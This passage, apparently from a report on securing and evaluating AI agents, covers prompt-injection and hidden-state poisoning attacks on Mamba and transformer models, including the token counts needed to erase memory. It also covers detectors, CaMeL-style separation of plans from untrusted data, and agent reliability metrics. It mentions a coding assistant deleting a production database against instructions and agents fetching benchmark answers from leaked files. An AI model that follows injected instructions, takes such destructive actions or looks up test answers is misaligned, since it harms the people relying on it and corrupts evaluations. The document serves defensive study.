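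The setting an agent works in can matter just as much. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, which safeguards reduced to 57.1%. In July's browser tests, attackers succeeded on 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards and on none once Anthropic added probes and a filter on the agent's actions. The next section covers design-level defences of this kind.

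Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system and risk detection with every attempt. This reasoning is fair for an attacker who hides an instruction in a web page and never sees the result. It applies less well to the refund agent, whose hostile customer reads every answer and can open as many chats as the shop allows.

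Comparing developers is harder still. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI published a single robustness score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks. The score was 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. Even if this means that 3.7% of those attacks succeed, readers can't tell whether the failures are scattered or concentrated in a few tasks, or how many attempts an adaptive attacker would need.

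## Designs meant to limit what an attacker can disturb

Even when a model can't reliably recognise hostile text, its designers can limit what that text affects. The network's architecture determines whether new text can erase older text, and the software around it determines which text can influence which actions.

### How each network stores earlier text

When a transformer processes a token, it stores a set of numbers that it can use directly when processing later tokens. This store grows with the length of the text. An attacker who adds text after an instruction can weaken the instruction's effect on the model but can't change the numbers stored for it.

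A state-space model has only its fixed-size hidden state. In Mamba, a widely used family of such models, each number in that state follows an update that, in simplified form, is

h ← a·h + (1 − a)·u, with a = e^(−Δ).

Here u is the contribution of the current token, and Δ is a positive number the network computes from that token. This is the scalar example with a factor that varies. A token with Δ = 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state, while one with Δ = 3 keeps only 5%. Six tokens in a row with Δ = 3 would leave less than one part in ten million of the old state, and the model can't reread the text.

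These models forget even without an attacker. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove in *Repeat After Me* that a model with a fixed-size state can't reliably copy random text containing more information than the state can hold. This limit is high, since a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens, but in practice models fall well short of it. They trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 50 tokens. On longer strings, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' declined more gradually.

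The transformers instead failed when a long sequence occurred twice. They found their place in a string by looking for an earlier match to the last few tokens. An attacker might therefore try to erase a state-space model's record of an order, but confuse a transformer with a near-copy of the order.

### Attacks on the hidden state

In a study first published in January 2026, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested whether a short piece of text could make a model forget what came before. Suppose each token of the attack preserves at most a fraction ρ of the old state, whose size is H, and the last token adds a contribution of size m. The new contribution outweighs what remains of the old state once the number of tokens exceeds

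ln(H/m) / (−ln ρ).

If the old state is ten times as large as m and ρ is 0.5, four tokens are enough.

The RoBench-25 benchmark uses 120 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference. The model reads one abstract, then the attack, then six unrelated abstracts, and answers two true-or-false questions about the first. A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means every answer was right. The table gives results for seven attacks written in ordinary language, tested with a reminder to focus on the first abstract just before the questions. The hybrid models combine state-space layers with the attention layers of a transformer.

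| Model | Network | No attack | Average under attack | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | State-space | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | State-space | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini, 52 billion | Hybrid | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 30 billion | Hybrid | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Transformer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | Transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

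Without the reminder, the attacks cut Mamba's score by an average of 62%, from 0.24 to 0.09. The share of correct answers fell by only about 7 percentage points, from 62% to about 55%. Across all versions of the prompt, five of the seven attacks had statistically significant effects of 5 to 8 percentage points each.

The reminder nearly doubled Mamba's average score under attack. It came after the attack, so it couldn't have restored information the state no longer held. Erasure is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although the scores are low enough that chance could have affected the result.

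The seven attacks had mixed effects on Mamba-2, so Le Mercier and colleagues had another model propose new ones. Of 95 attempts, 37 reduced Mamba-2's accuracy to chance or below. But its accuracy was only 56% before the attacks, and it was still about 46% under the strongest ones. The researchers excluded 38 attacks from a similar search against Mamba because the scoring software had cut the first letter off each answer, making accuracy appear to fall almost to zero.

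The hybrids were much harder to disrupt. An attack containing a special control token reduced Jamba's score to zero, but it did the same to Pythia, so it doesn't show a weakness specific to state-space layers. Nemotron and the transformers trained to follow instructions resisted it.

Prompt injections provide better evidence against Jamba, which was more vulnerable to them than two Llama transformers. Adding a distracting passage before the injected instruction raised the attack success rate from 49% to 74% for Jamba and from 40% to 51% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but lowered it from 27% to 17% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. However, the passage combined several techniques. One of them, a fake answer that makes the original task look finished, on its own multiplied the success rate by about 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama, so that technique doesn't depend on state-space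 layers.

### Architecture, training and size

Pythia is the closest match to Mamba because it has the same number of parameters, training data and context window. But its accuracy was near chance before the attack, so it had little room to fall. SmolLM3 started with much higher accuracy and lost almost none of it, but it was trained on different data from Mamba and was also trained to follow instructions. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no open Mamba model of similar size with such training. So neither comparison can separate the effect of architecture from the effect of training.

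They base their argument on the mechanism instead. After their best six-token attack, the first layer's state pointed in almost the same direction whether or not an abstract had come before the attack (cosine similarity 0.997). This is good evidence that an attack can dominate one layer. Yet most attacks optimised for that effect damaged the answers less than the ordinary-language attacks did, so disrupting the first layer isn't enough to make the whole model forget.

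Older studies of image classifiers show that a ranking of architectures can easily change. Researchers had reported that transformers resisted attacks better than convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) objected that the compared models differed in training data, size and training method. When both were trained with the same recipe, convolutional networks resisted adversarial changes to images about as well as transformers, though transformers coped better with unfamiliar kinds of images.

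*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) also used matched training settings for its 49 standard designs, but found almost the opposite. Transformers were better against deliberate attacks, and convolutional networks were better against natural noise.

The type of attack can also change which architecture is more robust. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, trained 20 image classifiers on attacks that limited the change to each pixel value. Against these attacks, a convolutional network called WideResNet classified 55% of images correctly and a transformer called PVTv2 classified 46%. When the attacks instead limited the total change across the image, WideResNet fell to 24% while PVTv2 stayed at 46%.

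*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also found that which model was more accurate under attack depended on the training method. The paper tested the state-space image classifiers Mamba and Mega (which adds attention) on small photographs under a strong set of attacks. Mamba was more accurate with one form of adversarial training (33% versus 26%), while Mega was more accurate with another (38% versus 30%).

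These studies involve changes to pixels, so we can't use them to predict which language model would make a safer refund agent. But they are a good reason to distrust a general claim that one architecture is more robust, especially if the claim is based on only seven attacks and on models that were trained differently.

### Detecting an attack on memory

*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) proposes screening documents before the main model reads them. A small Mamba model processes the text, and a separate classifier uses the Mamba model's layer outputs to label each token as part of an attack or not. The detector handles about 1,000 tokens per second and works with any main model.

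They tested the detector on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: unchanged, with attacks inserted, and with harmless phrases inserted in the same places. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that contain an attack) and recall (the share of documents with an attack that the detector flags). The detector scored 99.3% when it had seen the same attacks in training and 96.9% when each attack was new but resembled others. It averaged 91.6% across structurally different groups of attacks, with a low of 82.2%.

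These scores depend on the test set, in which a third of the documents contained an attack. The published precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% for familiar attacks and 9% for the hardest group. If one résumé in 1,000 contained an attack, even the lower rate would produce about four false alarms for every attack found. The researchers recommend human review, partly because the detector often makes mistakes on punctuation and the word "I", so some writing styles could lead to more errors than others.

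It is also unclear whether the detector recognises damaged memory or only text that resembles an attack. The earlier study on poisoning reports a correlation of −0.97 between the size of one middle layer's output and the model's score, but the attack that produced the largest output had no significant effect on accuracy. For prompts with the reminder, the correlation calculated from the output sizes and corrected scores in that study's tables is only about −0.1.

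*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors memory more directly, by tracking the spectral radius of the state update at each token. In trained state-space models, this radius is usually about 0.95 to 0.99. Even a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the time that a trace of earlier text lasts, as in the scalar example. Bonetto's attack lowered the radius from 0.98 to 0.32 and reduced accuracy on four kinds of task by 42 to 53 percentage points.

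The monitor's F1 score was 96.1% against attackers who ignored it and 84.2% against the strongest adaptive attackers. It is better tested than CLASP, whose evaluation included no adaptive attacks. But Bonetto's paper is a preprint by a single researcher and reports much greater damage than the other study, so the result needs independent replication.

### Separating instructions from data

A network with perfect memory could still follow a hostile instruction. A different kind of defence keeps outsiders' text from controlling an agent's actions. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one such defence, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes it as dividing the work between two models and a program that enforces rules.

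Suppose a manager at the shop tells an agent, "Send the delivery report to the colleague named in Tom's latest email." An attacker has sent an email in Tom's name. It gives the attacker's own address and adds an instruction to send the customer list as well. The agent would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads only the manager's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address, opens the report and sends it to that address.
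2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches tags to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
3. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the email and returns the address. It may believe the instruction about the customer list, but the program contains no step that opens the list, so nothing happens.
4. The interpreter tags the returned address as coming from the email. It already has a tag on the report that allows only shop staff to read it.
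5. Before sending the report, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the action and the tags. The attacker's address doesn't belong to a member of staff, so the policy blocks the email.

Separating the models stops the attacker from adding a step, but without the tags, the attacker could still corrupt an approved one. Restricting the agent's tools wouldn't be enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an injected instruction can make it hide sensitive data in an email that looks normal.

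The tags are a form of information-flow control, a long-established technique in computer security. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels data as trusted or untrusted, and as secret or public. When a program combines values, the result normally inherits the strictest labels. A summary that combines the shop's private sales figures with a stranger's email would be secret and untrusted. The shop could then block any payment whose amount depends on untrusted text, even if that text has passed through several summaries.

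### What the separation guarantees

Hostile data can't add a tool call to the plan or send a value where the policies forbid it, provided that the planner receives only trusted text and that the interpreter, tags and policies are correct. This holds however many times an attacker tries, even if every attempt fools the second model. By contrast, a model that resists 99.9% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts.

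*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states that designs of this kind assume that the user, the planning model and the tools can be trusted. Their guarantee therefore does not cover a bug in the payment tool or an error the planning model makes without being attacked.

The assumption that the user is trusted also fails for the refund agent, because the hostile customer makes the request. To use CaMeL, the shop would have to treat customers' messages as untrusted data and take the plan from its own refund policy.

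The design also lowers the share of tasks completed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions, with "comparable task performance". This is a second-hand summary, and "comparable" could still mean a noticeable drop. If the share of completed tasks fell by five percentage points, staff at a shop with 1,000 requests a day would have to handle 50 more of them.

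### Wrong answers, fixed plans and missing policies

A safe action can still be based on a false statement. If a customer lies about a torn jacket, the tags show that the claim came from the customer but not whether it is true, so the agent could pay an undeserved $80 refund without breaking any rule. The design was only meant to limit the damage, and the tags help staff see which facts need checking, but the shop would still need some way to verify claims.

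Another objection is that some tasks need untrusted text to influence the plan. A manager may ask an agent to do whatever a supplier's email requests, or to fix a program by following its error messages. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that fixed plans break easily in changing environments, where even a harmless error such as a missing software package can stop the work.

For predictable tasks, the planner can write several branches in advance. For example, the second model might classify a complaint as late delivery, damage or wrong size, and the interpreter would follow the matching branch. A customer could lie to reach the most generous branch but couldn't create a new one.

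For less predictable tasks, *Architecting Secure AI Agents* proposes letting the agent revise its plan and policies as it works, while a separate component checks each action against the current policy. This should let the agent finish more tasks, but it weakens the guarantee, because an attacker who can write the error message that prompts a revision may also influence the new plan. The protection then depends on the model that makes the revision, unless fixed rules limit what that model can change.

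Finally, someone has to write the policies. A rule that allowed reports to go only to staff would also block a legitimate report to the shop's accountant, and an attacker could get around a rule that allowed any business address by registering one. The shop would need to decide such cases for every tool that can cause harm and update the rules when its practices change.

Checking the plans themselves is also difficult. CaMeL writes them in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* explains that features such as flexible data types make it hard to prove in advance where information will go. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before running it, though this can't show that the shop has chosen the right rules. The rules can also require something to happen eventually, for example that every approved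 refund gets paid.

Newer defences are claimed to give up less usefulness. *ActGuard* (2026) describes a system that audits an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The paper reports that, on the AgentDyn benchmark, ActGuard outperformed CaMeL, two other systems that restrict execution, warnings in the prompt, and filters that look for injected text. It also reports a low attack success rate on all three models tested, with almost as many tasks completed as without an attack. But ActGuard's developers ran the comparison, and two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025 or earlier. A low attack success rate on a benchmark is also weaker evidence of security than a rule enforced by software, since adaptive attackers beat most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

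## Measuring repeatability, degradation and collapse

A limit built into the payment tool holds on every run, but most of what the refund agent does depends on a model, which can settle a claim correctly on one run and get the same claim wrong on another. A benchmark that runs each task once can't reveal this inconsistency.

### Success on every run

The usual measure of repeatability is pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds in all k runs of a task, averaged over tasks. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k runs. As k grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises.

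τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite one of its results: OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single run but only 25% on all of eight runs.

If every task had the same 61% chance of success and the runs were independent, GPT-4o would have completed only about 2% of the tasks eight times in a row (0.61⁸). If it had always completed the same 61% of tasks and never the others, its score over eight runs would have stayed at 61%. The measured 25% lies between these extremes, so the tasks differed in difficulty, but chance also decided the outcome of many of them. For example, a model that always completes a quarter of the tasks and has a 48% chance on each of the others would score about 61% on a single run and 25% over eight.

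Raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates pass^k on average when there are few runs. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimate of pass^k is the fraction of k-run subsets in which every run succeeded, C(c, k)/C(n, k). With four successes in five runs and k = 3, this is 4/10, or 40%, whereas 0.8³ is 51%.

Benchmarks also start every run from the same state. If the refund agent saves notes between runs, the runs are no longer independent, and one bad note can spoil every later run.

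### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues measure repeatability alongside three other dimensions of reliability. Each of their twelve metrics runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average divergence between the action frequencies of two runs |
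| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits that turn one run's action sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
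| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions have new wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a successful task has higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
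| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, counting only tasks that have one |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety is separate:

Safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity.

An agent that commits a moderate violation (severity 0.5) in 2% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits the worst kind of violation (severity 1) in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging can hide rare but severe failures. But the safety score is itself an average, so the shop would also need to look at the worst cases.

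Some changes don't show up in the robustness ratios either. If new wording makes an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, its accuracy stays the same and it scores a perfect 1, although twenty customers would have received a different outcome.

The final version of the study covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, up from 14 in the first version. The agents worked on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent ran every task five times, then worked from five paraphrases of the instructions. In the fault test, tools failed with a probability of 20%. None of these disturbances was an attack. After each run, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked for rule violations.

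Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Agents handled tool failures well, but paraphrased instructions still reduced many models' accuracy. Calibration improved noticeably, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and getting that amount right is the refund agent's central task.

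Agents were also more consistent in which actions they took than in what order. Part of this gap is built into the paper's formulas, because two runs with different mixes of actions must also have different sequences, and the score for order can never exceed the score for mix.

### A corrected formula

The preprint calculated outcome consistency differently:

C = 1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂)),

where s² is the sample variance, which divides by K − 1 instead of the number of runs K. When each run either succeeds or fails, s² equals p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). If the runs disagree at all, C is therefore 1 − K/(K − 1), or −1/(K − 1). With five runs, this is −0.25 whether one run succeeds or four do. The software then replaced negative values with 0. Unanimous tasks scored 1 and all others scored 0, so the metric only counted the tasks on which all the runs agreed.

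Princeton's *Methodology* still gives the old formula. The final paper and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, have corrected it after several readers reported the mistake. The new formula divides the observed variance, p̂(1 − p̂), by 0.25, its largest possible value. This gives

C = 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂) = (2p̂ − 1)².

A task that succeeds in four of five runs now scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

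The correction also changes the meaning of an earlier result. *New Paper*, a summary of the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Under the old formula, this was the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome.

The new metric still depends on accuracy. Over five runs, an agent with a 10% chance of success on every task scores 0.71 on average, and one with a 50% chance scores 0.20, so an agent can look much less consistent as it becomes more successful. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps partly because the smaller models kept failing the same tasks.

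### The latest scores

The tracker's newest scores include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but no later models. The table shows five of the 15 agents.

| Rank | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Discrimination | Brier score | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
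| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.83 |

The last-ranked agent succeeds on one task in six but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. The Brier score accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in overall reliability between the first- and last-ranked agents.

An agent can get a good Brier score without predicting which tasks it will fail. The third-ranked agent has the highest accuracy, but its discrimination is 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. If it had reported 80% confidence on every task, its Brier score would have been 0.84 instead of 0.81. For the refund agent, discrimination matters more than the combined Brier score, because the shop wants to send doubtful claims to staff.

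While preparing the final version, the Princeton team also found ways agents could get the GAIA answers. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, and some agents found copies of the benchmark online. The team removed the answer from the file and blocked common copies. An agent that looked up the answer every time would have appeared highly consistent, so the leaks could have distorted the consistency results as well as accuracy.

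Measuring reliability separately from accuracy may become unnecessary once accuracy is high enough. In their summary, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for this, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their own trend would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they reject it because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

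### Success on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues vary task length systematically, which the Princeton study does not. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks for each combination of subject and length. The four length groups are based on how long a task would take a person: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Ten open models attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds, and 23,392 of the planned 23,760 runs remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

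The study proposes four metrics. The reliability decay curve plots pass^k against task length. The variance amplification factor compares how widely results vary on long and short tasks. The graceful degradation score gives partial credit. The meltdown onset point is the step at which an agent's behaviour appears to collapse.

The decay curve is defined using pass^k, but the published curves show success on a single run. Average success across the ten models was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, then 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% as the tasks got longer. Rankings also changed with length. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B both succeeded on about 75% of the shortest tasks, but on the longest they succeeded on 34.3% and 54.5% respectively. Two of the paper's tables give success rates for the same experiment that differ by up to five points, so small differences should be read with caution.

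The drop in score varied greatly by field. The average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. METR's time horizons also measure tasks in human time, so they can hide the same kind of difference.

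Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. They treat the 30-minute to 2-hour tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones and raise the short-task success rate to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts 33%, and the measured rate was 22%. But eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, should have reached 74% and reached 85%. They attribute the faster fall to errors clustering in the same runs, but clustering alone would make success fall more slowly.

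Another finding suggests that the longer tasks were harder from the start. On the shortest tasks, 1% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before it completed the first part, compared with 25% on the longest. These runs failed before errors from earlier parts could accumulate.

The paper recommends dividing long tasks into short ones and estimates that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. But 92.9% is the chance of completing one part. If the parts are independent, the chance of completing all of them is 80% for three parts and 74% for four, and the latter is lower than the rate for the undivided task. Dividing the work helps only if something checks each part and repeats the ones that fail.

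In a trial run, some models ran on free accounts with a daily limit, which they reached after the short tasks but before the long ones. The missing results inflated these models' apparent success by up to 15%, and the same problem could affect any test of long tasks. The researchers replaced the models and recommend reporting the share of planned runs that finish.

### Partial credit

The graceful degradation score divides each task into three to six weighted parts. On a task to fix a slow database query, an agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. This partial credit distinguishes agents that would get the same pass-or-fail score. On tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.55, although it completed only 39% of them.

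Partial credit is useful when someone can finish the work, but less suitable when a mistake does harm. An agent that speeds up the query but damages the data could still earn 0.8. A refund agent that finds the order, applies the right policy and then pays the wrong customer might earn a similar score. The score counts what the agent completed and deducts nothing for damage, so it needs a separate safety measure.

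### Variance amplification mostly reflects accuracy

The variance amplification factor is the variance of success rates across longer tasks divided by the variance across shorter ones. Khanal and colleagues found that the best models had the highest values, and they call a high factor a sign of capability rather than instability.

A simple calculation explains most of this result. When results are 0 or 1 and the average success rate is p, their variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The last column of the table uses only the two average success rates.

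| Model | Success, up to 30 minutes | Success, over 30 minutes | Reported factor | Ratio of p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
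| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The factor therefore adds little to the two success rates. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest value because it fails almost every long task, which leaves almost no variance.

The factor also measures variation between tasks, not between runs of the same task. An agent that always completes half the long tasks and never completes the others has the largest possible variance, yet it is perfectly repeatable. Khanal and colleagues suggest choosing models with both a high factor and high success on long tasks. If two models both succeed on 83% of long tasks, following that advice would mean choosing one that has dropped from 93% over one that has stayed at 83%.

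### An alarm that can miss loops

To detect meltdowns like those in the original Vending-Bench, Khanal and colleagues measure how varied an agent's last five tool calls are, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the five calls that go to tool i. The alarm sounds when H is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five calls earlier. With five calls, H can take only seven values, five of which appear here.

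| Last five calls | H in bits | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| All to the same tool | 0 | No |
| Three to one tool, one each to two others | 1.37 | No |
| Two each to two tools, one to a third | 1.52 | No |
| Two to one tool, one each to three others | 1.92 | Yes |
| Each to a different tool | 2.32 | Yes |

The threshold therefore amounts to using at least four different tools in five calls. An agent working normally can meet this condition by listing a directory, reading a file, editing it, running the tests and reading the file again. Reading one file over and over gives an entropy of 0 and never sets off the alarm, although looping is one of the behaviours that define a meltdown.

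This casts doubt on what the paper calls the meltdown paradox. The two models with the highest partial-credit scores, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, also set off the alarm most often on the longest tasks, in 19% and 13% of runs. No other model exceeded 4%. Khanal and colleagues suggest that capable models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral into repeated calls to the same tool. But repeated calls lower the entropy, so a simpler explanation is that these models use a wider range of tools. The paper reports the alarm rates but not how often the alarms matched a person's judgement.

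A separate check in the experiment stopped a run if the same call with the same arguments appeared at least three times in six steps. This is a better test for exact loops, though an agent could escape it by changing one word of a search each time. A stronger check would also test whether the work is progressing, for example whether any file has changed or any new information has arrived.

### Notes within a single task

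Khanal and colleagues also tested whether a memory helps. The standard scaffold gave the model its full conversation history. The other added a notepad that the model could write to with a tool, and copied the notepad into the system prompt on every turn.

On tasks longer than half an hour, no model gained from the notepad. The paper classes six models as hurt and four as unaffected. Kimi K2.5 lost the most in partial-credit score (0.14), followed by Mistral 24B (0.13), Qwen3 30B (0.08) and Mistral Nemo (0.06). The other two models classed as hurt each lost 0.03, the same size as a change for DeepSeek V3 that the paper calls neutral, so the evidence of harm is clear for only four models. In an earlier trial with 19 tasks, Mistral Nemo had gained 0.05.

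Writing notes used up steps and rereading them used up tokens, and both were limited. The notes also mostly repeated the conversation history. Each run started in a fresh workspace, so notes couldn't help with later tasks. The result is a good reason not to add a notepad to a task that fits in the context window. We can't infer much from it about the refund agent, which needs its notes because last week's conversation is no longer in the context.

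### The same request in different words

Repeated runs also give a baseline for judging the effect of rephrasing. Suppose a refund agent changes its decision on 8% of claims when customers rephrase them. If it also changes its decision on 8% of claims when the wording stays the same, the rephrasing may have had no effect.

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes two statistical tests. The first takes the average agreement between pairs of final outputs and tests the hypothesis that agreement is perfect. This hypothesis is too easy to reject, because a single disagreement disproves it. If it is true, the test statistic is 0 divided by 0 and can't follow the normal distribution that the paper's theorem assigns to it. A more useful test would check whether agreement stays above a stated bound, such as 95%.

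The second test compares trajectories under the original wording with trajectories under the new wording. A similarity function gives each pair of runs a value up to 1, and the test statistic for one task is

D = S(original) + S(reworded) − 2S(between).

The first two terms are each the average similarity between different runs that use the same kind of wording, and the third is the average similarity between runs that use different kinds. If all three averages are 0.8, D is 0, and the agent varies no more between wordings than it does when it repeats a request. If only the similarity between wordings falls to 0.6, D rises to 0.4. Averaging D over many tasks shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. This test is better because its hypothesis allows for ordinary variation.

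The experiments used GPT-5-mini in the Codex scaffold and Kimi-K2 in OpenHands, with three trials per input. The tasks came from software repair, data transformation and a function-calling benchmark. When the tasks were reworded, pairs of runs either both succeeded or both failed 75% to 90% of the time. Changes to the task environment were more disruptive. When the function-calling tasks required XML instead of JSON, Kimi-K2's accuracy fell to 0.1% because it kept producing malformed XML.

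In another test, the researchers moved the description of a software bug from the prompt to a simulated issue tracker. Kimi-K2 then solved 25% of the problems. Its mix of actions stayed similar (0.93), but their order changed much more (0.55). Some change was unavoidable because the agent now had to fetch the description before it could start, so a different trajectory is not always a sign of instability.

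Tests of this kind also depend on the two requests meaning the same thing. In one version, random typos altered a web address in the bug report's expected output, which changed the task. Accuracy also declined gradually over three, six and ten rounds of paraphrasing a prompt, but some of that decline could come from meaning lost in the paraphrases.

The trajectory measures also ignore the arguments of a tool call. In an example from Raj and colleagues, two runs call the same function but only one fills in an optional argument, and the measures count the two actions as identical. For the refund agent, the measures would treat a $20 refund and a $200 refund as the same action.

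### Scores and failures in use

None of these studies shows that agents with worse scores fail more often after deployment. Rabanser and colleagues motivate their metrics with real incidents, such as Replit's coding assistant deleting a production database despite instructions not to. These incidents show that the failures matter, but they aren't evidence that the metrics would have predicted them.

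Stated confidence comes closest to a tested predictor, because the discrimination metric compares it directly with each task's outcome. Discrimination in the tracker ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, so even the best agent would give a failed task higher confidence than a successful one about a quarter of the time. Khanal and colleagues found that success on short tasks, another common predictor, didn't reliably identify the models that did best on long ones. Both results come from benchmarks, so they may not carry over to a shop's own claims.

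The evidence for the other measures is weaker still. A pass^k score estimates how often an agent will succeed repeatedly on tasks like those tested, but not how it will do on different ones. None of these studies tested whether consistent trajectories, a flatter decay curve or a higher partial-credit score leads to fewer incidents in use. The meltdown alarm went off most often for two of the best models, so it would be a poor way to choose between models.

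The shop could test the measures itself by scoring each version of the agent before release and then recording wrong payments, complaints and staff corrections per thousand claims. After several versions, it could see which scores had changed along with the failure rates. It would also have to have staff check a random sample of claims, because customers rarely complain about a refund that was too large.

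## What a test before deployment can establish

Before release, the shop has no failure records for its refund agent and must rely on a trial of limited size. Even if the agent never fails in the trial, it could still fail often in use.

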